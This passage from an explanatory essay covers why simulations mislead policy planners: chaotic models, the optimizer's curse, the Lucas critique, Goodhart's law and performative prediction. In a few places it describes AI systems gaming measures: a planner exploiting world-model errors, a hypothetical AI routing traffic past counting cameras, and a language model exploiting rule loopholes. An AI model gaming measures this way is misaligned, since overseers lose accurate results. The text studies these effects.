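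Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that even a tiny structural error can make forecasts useless. They imagine a pond of fast-breeding fish, in which $r_t$ is the population in week $t$ as a share of the most that the pond can hold. An apprentice forecasts it with the equation

$$r_{t+1} = 4r_t(1-r_t).$$

The true equation is the apprentice's equation with a little of a slightly different curve mixed in. Given the same population this week, the two equations give populations for next week that differ by at most 0.005, so an ecologist who checked the apprentice's equation against a week's data would probably be very pleased with it.

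The pond is chaotic, so a tiny difference in the population now leads to a very different one later (the butterfly effect). Frigg and colleagues allow for this by starting from 1,024 slightly different populations and counting how many end up in each range. When they use the true equation, the forecast gets vaguer with time, but the real population still falls where the forecast gives a high probability. The apprentice's forecast looks much the same as the true one for four weeks. By the eighth week the two hardly overlap, and the apprentice's forecast gives a high probability to populations that won't occur. When Frigg and colleagues repeated the calculation from 2,048 starting points, the apprentice's eight-week forecast agreed with the true one in about a quarter of cases, and in almost half it was about as far off as in the first example.

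They call this the hawkmoth effect, after a less conspicuous relative of the butterfly. Small forecast errors can also lose money. When the apprentice opens a casino and sets the odds from his four-week forecasts, which look nearly right, gamblers who know no more about fish than he does soon win all his money. Frigg and colleagues simulated 2,048 such casinos, each starting with £1 million. Most went bust within a few rounds, and the last one went bust after 40.

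The pond doesn't contradict the simulation lemma, which measures a model's error by comparing the probabilities of exact outcomes. An equation that predicts 0.500 has no outcome in common with one that predicts 0.495, so the apprentice's error by this measure is 100% at every step where the equations differ, however slightly. With an error that large, the lemma guarantees nothing.

Frigg and colleagues conclude from the pond that anyone who makes forecasts with a nonlinear model, in which effects are not proportional to causes, should first show that the model is "structurally stable". Roughly, this means that a slight change to its equations changes its behaviour only slightly. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that a lack of structural stability is much less alarming than it sounds. A model is unstable in the mathematical sense if just one model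 with slightly different equations behaves very differently, even if all the other models near it give almost the same forecasts. Astronomers predict the solar system extremely well even though it is structurally unstable.

Nabergall and colleagues also deny that the two fish equations are similar. Mixing a small amount of any curve into the apprentice's equation can leave the one-week difference just as low, so a low difference proves little. Climate modellers, they say, find that most small changes to a model's structure make little difference, though some make a great deal. A week or more before Hurricane Sandy reached the United States in 2012, a European weather model accurately predicted that it would hit New York, while an American model predicted that it would go out to sea. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that scientists have to judge each model on the evidence.

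Frigg and Smith (2022) reply in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* that these criticisms fail, and maintain that structural error limits what an unstable model can forecast even in principle. Bschir and Braunack-Mayer take a middle position in *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*. They think statisticians have many good tools for handling uncertainty about a model's form, but concede that climate models face serious limits.

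Nabergall and colleagues are right that one fish pond doesn't show that most models fail like this. But planners lack the long record that weather forecasters use to judge their models. A city may be able to check its freeway model against a few months of data before it has to decide, but Nabergall and colleagues say such short-term agreement proves little.

### One outcome out of many

Even a planner with a perfect model may not know what will happen, because small early accidents can determine the outcome. Researchers can rarely observe this, since they can't rerun history. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did so on a small scale by running eight versions of the same market.

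Their experiment, Music Lab, ran on a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Salganik and colleagues used this group's downloads as a measure of each song's quality. They randomly assigned the other participants to one of eight "worlds", where people also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All the worlds began with the same songs and no downloads.

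The worlds produced different hits. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A song's share of the downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no download counts. In every world where people could see the counts, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than in that group. Salganik and colleagues ran one version of the experiment with the songs in random positions on a grid, and a second with the songs listed in order of downloads, which made other people's choices more noticeable. Both the inequality and the unpredictability were greater in the second version.

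A record company could not have predicted which world it would be in, however much it researched the songs or the listeners. The participants were responding only to one another, not to a policy or a forecast. Something similar could happen beside a new freeway, where the first warehouse to open at a junction may attract others that would have done just as well at the next one. Pop songs are probably an extreme case, since their success depends on little besides taste and imitation, while traffic also depends on where homes and jobs already are. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets than on their website.

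A planner can run a simulation many times to see the spread of outcomes. The freeway might succeed in 70 runs out of 100, but the city will get only one outcome. An insurer that sells thousands of policies can rely on the average, but a city with a single freeway also has to ask whether it could cope with one of the 30 failures. If the freeway fails, nobody can tell from that alone whether the city was unlucky or the model was wrong.

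### The best plan in the model

Simulation lets planners try out hundreds of plans and pick the best, but picking this way makes the model's errors worse. Suppose that 20 plans all have a true value of 0, and that the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 1.87 on average, although the plan is worth no more than the others.

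Each of the 20 estimates is unbiased, but picking the highest introduces a bias, because a plan is more likely to come top if the error happens to be in its favour. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. The bias grows as more plans are compared. With three equally good plans, the winner looks 0.85 too good on average, and with a thousand, about 3.24 too good.

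The exaggeration shrinks if some plans really are better than others, because winning then depends less on luck. With three plans whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the winner by 0.54 on average. Smith and Winkler originally printed this second figure as 0.22. After a consultant noticed a problem, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure, which they attributed to an error in their simulation.

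If the plans are equally good, the planner will be disappointed but will not have chosen badly. The curse does more harm when the model's estimates are less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose the city could also resurface its existing roads, and knows from long experience that this is worth exactly 1. The 20 unfamiliar plans are all worth 0, but at least one of them will look better than resurfacing about 97% of the time. A city that always picks the plan with the highest estimate will therefore tend to choose unfamiliar plans, for which its model is least reliable.

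The usual statistical remedy is to distrust high estimates in proportion to how noisy they are. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's article and a similar one from the following year both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats each plan as one of a family. If the true values of such plans vary around 0 with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the planner should multiply each estimate by

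$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, for instance, an estimate of 2 shrinks to 0.4. But the planner needs values for $\tau$ and $\sigma$, and the natural source is a record of how earlier plans of the same kind turned out.

AI systems that plan in learned world models can search much harder than a committee can. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) studied the effects of this search in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* In one task, a simulated agent has to get through a door into the next room. The planning program tries 300 sequences of actions in a world model, keeps the 30 that seem to end closest to the goal, generates new ones like them, and repeats. After each round, Tian and colleagues carried out the plan in a separate simulator, which stood in for the real world.

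The plan succeeded in 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30, and 28% after 60, even though the plans' scores from the world model kept improving. The round-30 plan failed in about half of the problems that some earlier plan had solved. In one case the model predicted that the agent would reach its goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

This didn't happen in every case. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planning program. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six on at most 8%. But they couldn't use the model's own ratings to spot the bad plans. On the door task, those ratings distinguished failing plans from working ones about as well as a coin toss would. Forbidding actions outside the range of the training data helped only partly, because some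 of the bad plans combined actions within that range in a sequence that the model mispredicted.

Tian and colleagues found a fairly good repair. A small second network takes the movement the model predicts and infers which actions would have caused it, and the planning program then penalises plans whose actions don't match. Success on the door task rose from 39% to 76%, though the network can catch only errors that show up as a mismatch between action and movement. The team could also measure the problem because they could tolerate hundreds of failures, which a city can't.

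*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a world model must put some worse plan ahead of a better one unless it ranks every plan correctly or rates all plans the same. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can adjust its plans by arbitrarily small amounts. Under these assumptions, no useful model can be so cautious that it sometimes fails to tell two plans apart but never puts the worse one first.

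The reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also gives a limit on how far ahead one can plan without risking a large one. If the planner accepts reversals of up to $k$ points, a horizon shorter than $\sqrt{k/\delta}$ steps is safe. This is an effective horizon, because the calculation gives later steps less and less weight. With a monthly error $\delta$ of 0.1% and a tolerance of 10 points, the limit is about 100 months. To extend it to 240 months, the city would need to reduce $\delta$ to about 0.017%.

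The simulation lemma also limits the loss from using a model to choose a plan. Lobel and Parr show that the plan that looks best in the model is worse than the actual best plan by at most twice the maximum error in the model's estimate for a single plan. The bound is twice that error because the model may overrate the chosen plan and underrate the best one, each by the full amount.

### Testing a plan in many models

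The main reply to these problems is that planners can run each plan in many models with different assumptions and find out where it fails. They can then prefer a plan that does acceptably in most of the models over one that does best in a single model. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed this approach under the name "robust decision making".

Suppose the city has three options and four models of air and traffic, and scores each result in points, with higher being better.

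| Option | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New freeway | 10 | 9 | 7 | −4 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Wider existing road | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.25 | 4 |
| Build nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The freeway scores best in three of the four models and has the highest average. But in Model D, the only one that includes the hill, it does more harm than building nothing. The last column shows each option's largest "regret", the most it falls short of the best option in any model. By this measure the wider road is the safest choice, since it never falls more than 4 points short.

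The city can also use the comparison to decide what to find out next. The freeway is a good idea unless the hill traps dirty air, which the city can measure before building starts. If a single model had averaged over the possibilities, it might have reported 5.5 points, and the city might never have considered the hill.

AI researchers and economists have formalised the same idea. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes methods that choose the plan with the best worst case across a set of models, and it also describes how economists optimise against the most damaging errors a model might contain. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise allow a guarantee to cover a set of world models. A verifier could then prove that the wider road scores at least 4 points in all four models, which would be more useful than a proof that the freeway scores 10 in Model A.

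Somebody has to decide which models to include. If the city includes every conceivable model, every plan will fail in some of them, even building nothing. If it includes only models its own engineers like, it may be testing the same assumption several times. A plan that succeeds in nine models out of ten doesn't have a 90% chance of success, because those nine may be nearly identical.

Choosing the plan that works in the most models still means searching through many plans, so the chosen plan may again have won partly by luck. Modellers can guard against this by setting a few models aside, choosing the plan without them, and then testing it on them. If the errors in these models are independent of those in the first set, the second estimate won't be biased in that plan's favour. Rerunning the original model with different random numbers doesn't give the same protection, because the new runs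 have the same structural errors.

Precautions of this kind don't work when all the models leave out the same cause. Nabergall and colleagues mention the ozone hole over the Antarctic. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in spray cans and refrigerators, helped create it through chemical reactions on the surface of polar clouds. A model without those reactions would not have produced a hole under any starting conditions, so a thousand such models would all have failed to predict it.

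## What if people change their behaviour when the policy changes?

The chemistry behind the ozone hole worked the same way before and after governments banned CFCs. People are less constant. A new charge or subsidy gives them reasons to act differently, so a model built on how they used to act may fail once the policy begins, even if it was accurate until then. This is one form of reflexivity, the way people's reactions to a policy or forecast change the outcome being forecast. (Reactions to a published forecast are a separate problem.)

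### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s, the main statistical models of the economy implied that a country could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation. Some economists saw simulations with these models as a case for higher inflation. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that such simulations provide no useful information about what a policy change would do.

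In Lucas's example, producers can see the price of their own goods but not what is happening to prices everywhere else. Suppose a baker finds that bread is selling for more than expected. Perhaps people want more bread, which is a reason to bake more, or perhaps all prices are rising, which isn't. The baker has to guess how much of the surprise is peculiar to bread. If relative prices vary with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the general price level varies around what people expected with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best guess is the fraction

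$$\lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2},$$

the same formula that planners can use to shrink a noisy estimate. Adding up all the producers gives

$$y - y^* = \lambda\beta\,(\pi - \pi^e),$$

where $y - y^*$ is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal trend, $\pi$ is inflation, $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expected, and $\beta$ is how strongly producers respond to a better price for their own goods. Inflation therefore raises output only when it is higher than people expected.

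Suppose that $\lambda\beta$ is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. In years when inflation happens to be 4%, output is 1% above trend and more people have jobs. An economist who plots these years will find that each extra point of inflation reliably goes with an extra 0.5% of output. A simulation based on that relation will forecast that permanent inflation of 4% keeps output 1% above trend. But once producers expect 4%, the term in brackets is zero and output returns to trend, while inflation stays at 4%.

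The policy can also change the slope of the relation. If the government keeps trying to surprise people, the price level becomes harder to predict, and producers attribute less of any price rise to their own market. When $\sigma$ equals $\tau$, $\lambda$ is 1/2. If $\sigma^2$ then triples, $\lambda$ falls to 1/4, and the same surprise raises output by half as much.

More data from the years of 2% inflation would not have revealed the problem, because the relation held in those years. A good forecasting record wouldn't have revealed it either. Lucas pointed out that forecasters kept short-term predictions accurate by adjusting their equations to recent errors, and he thought this success had no bearing on whether the models could evaluate policies. A city should be equally cautious about what it learns from checking its traffic model against last year's counts.

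Such shifts in behaviour can be large in some cases, though Keynesian economists doubted that they explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. Lucas also considered a tax credit for firms that buy machines. Firms that think the credit is permanent buy somewhat more, while firms that expect it to end next year hurry to buy before it does. He calculated that if the credit typically lasts one year and is then absent for five, it could have about 4.5 times the effect predicted by a model that treats it as permanent, though he thought a more realistic model would give a somewhat lower figure. A city could make the opposite mistake by using drivers' responses to short-term changes in petrol prices to predict their response to a permanent road charge. Most people pay and wait when petrol is expensive for a month, but a permanent charge may lead them to change jobs or move house.

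Economists still treat the critique as a limit on their models. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) says that it applies to the paper's own method, and cites an exception for changes so modest that the public would take a long time to notice them. A small change in interest rates may qualify, but a city's first road charge won't.

Lucas did think that economists could forecast responses to a rule that the government follows consistently and that people understand. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". But he doubted that anyone could accurately assess the American tax credit of 1962, because it was so new that economists could hardly tell what rule firms thought the government was following. Rittel's one-shot operations tend to be new in the same way.

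The same reasoning applies when drivers grow more aggressive around self-driving cars, an example from Dalrymple and colleagues. Suppose another driver cuts in front of such a car every 100 miles, and one in 100,000 of these incidents ends in a crash. The car will then crash about once in 10 million miles. If drivers learn that it always brakes for them and start cutting in five times as often, it will crash about once in 2 million miles, even though the car hasn't changed. Dalrymple and colleagues say developers should assume such shifts will occur, since powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations.

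### Measures used as targets

People often mention Lucas's argument together with two "laws" about measurement. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote the economist Charles Goodhart's original statement that a statistical pattern usually breaks down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The social scientist Donald Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, warned that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor.

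Suppose a city gives its transport office a bonus if roadside cameras count fewer cars. The office can earn the bonus by directing drivers down side streets without cameras, so the count falls while the traffic stays the same. In Lucas's example, by contrast, nobody cheats or has a target to meet. The figures for inflation and output remain correct, and producers only revise their expectations.

Goodhart's wording is broad enough to cover both cases. A question-and-answer guide from Lancaster University says his law and the Lucas critique are very similar, though Goodhart's law is somewhat more pessimistic. But the remedies can be quite different. A city may prevent gaming by keeping its camera locations secret, whereas Lucas wanted governments to explain what they were doing.

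Gaming can also spoil a simulated trial when the AI system itself does it. A safety specification has to include some measure of traffic. If that measure is the count at the cameras, an AI system searching for schemes that reduce it may propose one that moves cars onto side streets without cameras, even if the transport office never suggested this.

### Predicting behaviour from its causes

The main reply to Lucas is to model why people act as they do. To build what they call a structural model, economists estimate what people want and what limits their choices, neither of which the policy is expected to change. They then use the model to work out what the same people would do under the new policy. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, an early response to Lucas, took a less thorough approach and reran two existing models of the American economy with expectations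 that responded to the policy.

Mexico provided a good test of a structural model when it began PROGRESA, which paid poor families whose children attended school regularly. The government randomly assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a control group. Payments averaged $55 a month, about a quarter of a family's income. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) tried to predict the programme's effects using data from families who had received no payments. They later published the study as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006), but the figures below come from the 2003 working paper.

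In Todd and Wolpin's model, a couple decides each year whether to try for another child and whether each existing child will go to school, work or stay at home. No family in the data had received money for sending a child to school, but a family whose child goes to school gives up the wage the child could have earned. Todd and Wolpin could therefore use differences in child wages to estimate how parents would respond to a payment.

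To see why this works, let $y$ be the rest of the family's income, $m$ the wage the child could earn and $g$ the payment for attending school. The family has $y+g$ if the child attends. If the child works, it has

$$y+m=(y+g)+(m-g).$$

A family with 1,000 pesos and a child who could earn 300 is offered 100 if the child attends school. It must choose between 1,100 pesos with the child in school and 1,300 with the child at work. An unsubsidised family with 1,100 pesos and a child who could earn 200 has the same choice. If the two families have similar preferences, the second family's behaviour predicts the first's.

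For girls aged 12 to 15 in the villages that were about to join, the model predicted that attendance would rise by 10.1 percentage points. In the experiment, it rose by between 7.9 and 10.3 points, depending on the method of calculation. Predictions based on the control villages were slightly below that range. These results are impressive for a programme with no precedent in the data, although Todd and Wolpin made their predictions after the experiment.

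The model was less accurate for boys. It predicted an effect about as large as for girls, but the measured effect was smaller and mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Todd and Wolpin studied only landless families, though, and among all families the programme's measured effect was about as large for boys as for girls. The model's biggest errors were for children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. It overestimated their attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys, although the experiment did not measure the effect on this group precisely.

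The model was also less accurate when it looked further ahead. When Todd and Wolpin simulated each family from the date of the marriage, using no later information about the family, predicted attendance for 12- to 15-year-olds was 6 to 10 points too low. Forecasts one year ahead were off by 0 to 5 points. They still used the long simulations to estimate that children whose parents had the programme throughout their marriage would get about half a year more schooling, which the experiment was too short to check.

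Todd and Wolpin had to assume that parents treat a peso from the government like a peso from a child's work. They note that Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago, who studied the same programme, dropped this assumption by using data from families who were already receiving the payments. A planner who has only one attempt won't have such data. Todd and Wolpin also had an unusually close substitute for the missing evidence, because a child's wage is similar to a school payment. A city's records contain nothing that similar to a new freeway.

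### Taxpayers that learn

Another way to meet Lucas's objection is to fill the simulation with agents that learn how to respond to each policy. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) does this for income tax. In its main simulation, four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money, while an AI planner sets tax rates and divides the revenue equally. The agents learn by trial and error how best to balance income against work, and the planner learns which taxes produce the best overall result. Zheng and colleagues first exposed the agents to highly random taxes to teach them to respond to a wide range of rates.

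They compared the planner's taxes with those from a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In a simple economy that fits the formula's assumptions, the two were almost the same. In one version of the wood-and-stone economy with four agents, the planner's taxes raised total welfare, weighted towards the poor, by 8% more than Saez's did. With ten agents, the advantage was 2%.

Some agents learned to avoid tax. The planner had set higher rates on middle incomes than on some larger ones, so agents could pay less by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. Suppose, for simplicity, that the tax is 50% on income between 40 and 160 coins and zero on everything else. An agent that earns 160 coins a year pays 60 every year, but one that earns 320 every other year pays 60 only in the years it earns. Zheng and colleagues had not programmed this strategy, and the agents didn't use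 it under a version of the American federal tax, whose rates rise with income.

Zheng and colleagues write that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because its agents adapt to the policy. That is fair within the game, but the agents can adapt only by moving, gathering, trading and building. They can't emigrate, incorporate or vote the planner out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the results depend on there being no responses beyond the actions the modellers included. Zheng and colleagues themselves warn against applying their conclusions to any real economy.

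Newer simulations use language models as taxpayers. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 100 of them incomes and personal histories based on American census data. A typical one is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who regards high taxes as a punishment for success. Another language model adjusted the tax rates, and its schedule raised welfare, as the simulation measures it, by 93% compared with the actual American schedule. A schedule found by trying many small changes raised it by 114%. These large gains are weak evidence about real taxes, partly because the welfare measure penalises workers' dissatisfaction with their taxes so heavily that being one tax bracket out of line halves a worker's annual utility.

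In some runs the workers could also vote for a new planner, which Karten and colleagues say mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules can evolve with the economy. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and left the third about 25% worse off. But the workers' only economic decision is how many hours to work each week, so although the entrepreneur can express objections to a tax better than the agents in the AI Economist can, the entrepreneur has fewer ways to avoid it.

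*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also has a language model set taxes for simulated households, and *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) proposes simulating whole populations this way. The approach is attractive because modellers no longer need to write a rule for every decision. Lucas's objection gives one reason to doubt that language models respond as real people do, since a model's predictions of how entrepreneurs react to tax are based on what people wrote under existing taxes.

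Han, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* that any part of any economic simulation learned from data may need refitting to the data that the new policy would produce, however sophisticated the agents are. They classified 737 studies and found hardly any in which the modellers repeatedly corrected the simulation against new observations of the real economy.

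### Strategies that nobody listed

Real taxpayers have accountants, who sometimes devise strategies that surprise the people who wrote the law. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could find such strategies in advance. They restored earlier versions of 32 sets of real rules, from before the authorities closed their loopholes. They then trained a language model to score as highly as possible under these versions, without telling it to look for loopholes.

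On average, its strategies exploited 61% of the loopholes that real amendments had closed. For airline tickets, a single strategy combined tricks covered by nine of the ten rule changes. After near-duplicates were removed, about 13% of the strategies matched no known amendment. Liu and colleagues tested these only in simulation, so some may be new loopholes and others may not work.

The model found 61% of the historical loopholes, but the method would probably do worse with a new law. Those loopholes came from news reports, forums and policy documents, so the model's training data may have included many of them. The simulator also converted each strategy into actions from a fixed list, so an original idea would earn nothing unless somebody had already listed the actions it needed.

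Searches like this are still useful before a policy starts. *LegalSim* (2025) recommends them for court procedures, and a city could try one on the exemptions to its road charge. Each strategy the search found would be another behaviour for a verifier to consider. But the city should not expect to find them all. Liu and colleagues trained a model on five of the rule sets, closing each loophole as the model exploited it, and it was still finding new ones after 100 rounds.

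## Can a forecast still come true once people have read it?

Some drivers react to a road charge by looking for loopholes. People also react to forecasts. If a city announces that its new road will be jammed, some drivers will keep away and the road may stay clear. The forecast would then be wrong, even if the simulation behind it was right about everything except how people would respond to the result.

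In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case, which he called the self-fulfilling prophecy. A sound bank, for example, can fail because its customers hear that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains the difference by imagining two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, as in a bank run, while "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a jam. Forecasts tend to fulfil themselves among trackers and defeat themselves among hermits.

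Both effects make a model's record hard to interpret. A bad model may look accurate because people acted on its forecasts, and a good one may look inaccurate because people avoided the trouble they had read about.

Rittel raised a more basic difficulty. A complete model would have to contain itself, because the model determines which consequences the planner can work out. He called this the paradox of self-containment because he thought no model could do it.

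Drivers react to a figure in the newspaper, not to the whole model that produced it. A model can therefore include a rule for how people respond to the figure without including a complete copy of itself, which would need another copy inside it, and so on. This removes the paradox for readers, but planners still can't see any consequence that their model leaves out.

### Allowing for the readers

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them false, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Two papers from 1954 concluded that at least one forecast will be correct even after people have read it, provided that the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The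 Predictability of Social Events*, considered forecasts of a commodity's price, and Herbert Simon considered election polls.

To see why, let $p$ be the share of drivers that the city says will use its new road, and $R(p)$ the share who use it after reading this. Suppose that

$$R(p) = 0.8 - 0.5p.$$

If the city forecasts that nobody will use the road, 80% of drivers will, so the forecast is too low. If it forecasts that everybody will, only 30% will, so the forecast is too high. As the forecast rises from 0 to 100%, the outcome changes without jumping, so it must equal the forecast somewhere in between. Solving $p = 0.8 - 0.5p$ gives $p = 0.8/1.5$, or about 53%. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, which here is a forecast that remains correct after people have read it and reacted to it.

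The argument works for any formula in which the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so some forecast from 0% to 100% is correct. Without these limits, the outcome could always be one more than the forecast, and no forecast would be right. For several figures at once, such as the traffic on ten roads, the same conclusion follows from a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which both papers used.

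The proof also works whichever way people react. Voters who see a poll may move towards the leading party (the bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (the underdog effect). Researchers disagree about how strong each effect is, according to Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*. A correct poll exists in either case, but a pollster can't work out what it is without knowing how voters will react.

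Palacio-Vera points out that a forecaster may never find the correct figure to publish, even though it exists, because finding it requires knowing the whole reaction $R$, including how far people will believe the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani therefore seem too optimistic in concluding that the main difficulty in predicting society is getting the private, unpublished forecast right.

For example, suppose that 60% of drivers would use the road without a forecast, and that only half of drivers pay attention to the city's forecast. The outcome is then $0.7 - 0.25p$, and the correct forecast is 56%. If the city wrongly assumed everyone was listening, it would publish 53%, and 57% of drivers would use the road. This error hardly matters for one road, but small errors can be more disruptive in a market. Palacio-Vera describes Rothschild's 1964 model of farm prices, in which the price can settle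 if the public forecast is perfect but never reaches equilibrium if the forecast is slightly wrong.

### Publishing and correcting

A city that doesn't know how drivers will react could publish a forecast, count the cars, publish that count as its next forecast, and repeat this until the forecast matches the count. Whether they ever match depends on how strongly drivers react. The table compares the road above with one where drivers react three times as strongly, so the share is $1.2 - 1.5p$, kept between 0 and 1. The correct forecast for the second road is 48%.

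| Round | Mild reaction: forecast → result | Strong reaction: forecast → result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% → 50% | 60% → 30% |
| 2 | 50% → 55% | 30% → 75% |
| 3 | 55% → 52.5% | 75% → 7.5% |
| 4 | 52.5% → 53.8% | 7.5% → 100% |
| 5 | 53.8% → 53.1% | 100% → 0% |
| 6 | 53.1% → 53.4% | 0% → 100% |

With the mild reaction, each result is half as far from the correct figure as the forecast was, so the forecasts soon settle at 53%. With the strong reaction, each result is one and a half times as far from the correct figure as the forecast was, so the city ends up alternating between predicting an empty road and a full one. Each of those forecasts is as wrong as it could be, although a forecast of 48% would have been correct at any point.

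A more cautious city could publish the midpoint between its last forecast and the result. With the strong reaction, its forecast would go from 60% to 45%, then 49%, then 48%. If the city knew the reaction followed a straight line, it could work out the line from the first two rounds and go directly to 48%. Both methods assume that drivers keep reacting the same way, even after the city has given them wrong forecasts.

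### Several correct forecasts, or none

Suppose traders are deciding whether to take a stall in a new market hall, and each wants to be where the others are. If the city forecasts that a share $p$ of them will come, a share $3p^2 - 2p^3$ does. Forecasts of 0, 50% and 100% would all be correct. A forecast of 40% would bring 35%, and if the city kept publishing each result as its next forecast, the hall would eventually empty. Starting from 60%, the same process would fill it.

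The city can't use a simulation to find out which of these forecasts is right, because each would come true if traders believed it. In choosing a forecast, the city is also choosing what happens to the hall. Palacio-Vera argues that in groups made up almost entirely of trackers, the obstacle to a correct public forecast is getting people to believe the forecaster. If traders doubted the city's announcement of a full hall, they would stay away and the forecast would be wrong.

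If behaviour jumps, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a navigation app sends every driver to the new road when the forecast is below 50% and none when it is 50% or more. Every forecast is then wrong. Individual drivers cause jumps too, but one person in 100,000 makes no practical difference. The large jumps come from rules with a cutoff, which are common in public services. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites research on schools in Wisconsin, where the likelihood of graduating jumps at a cutoff in the predicted probability. Schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chances fall below such a cutoff.

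Forecasters can get around sudden jumps in how people react by choosing at random between forecasts. Perdomo imagines an event whose true probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is right. But a forecaster who says 50% half the time and slightly more the other half will be right on average. The true probability will then be 51% half the time and about 49% otherwise, which averages to about 50%. Perdomo proves that forecasters can always efficiently find random forecasts that are right on average, however sharply people react.

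In this example, though, being right on average is of little use because each case is still close to a coin toss. If the forecast were 0, the event would happen only 1% of the time, so the forecaster would be off by one percentage point and almost certain of the outcome. Randomising also helps a school system with thousands of pupils much more than a city with one road, because the city publishes only one forecast and must accept the result.

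Rival forecasters add to the difficulty. Suppose drivers pay equal attention to the city's forecast and a navigation company's, and react mildly to the average of the two. If the company forecasts 30%, the city's correct forecast rises from 53% to 58%. The company will see that it was wrong and change its figure, and then the city will have to change its figure too. Both would be right if both forecast 53%, but neither can bring that about without the other.

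Using more information can make a correct public prediction impossible, even with a single forecaster. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to whole economies under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

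### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers now study these feedback loops as "performative prediction", a term from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). In the paper's example, a bank charges a customer a high interest rate because it thinks the customer is likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

Let $\theta$ stand for the numbers that define a predictive model, and $D(\theta)$ for the data that people generate once an organisation uses that model. Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's error on a case $z$. When predictions start to go wrong, organisations usually retrain, which means fitting a new model to the data that people generated under the last one:

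$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on its own data gives the same model back, which makes it a fixed point like the 53% forecast. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if

$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. Roughly, $\beta$ limits how abruptly the slope of the error function can change, and $\gamma$ sets how sharply the function must curve around its lowest point. For a single forecast judged by squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the ratio is the strength of the reaction, which is 0.5 for the mild road and 1.5 for the strong one. At a ratio of 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

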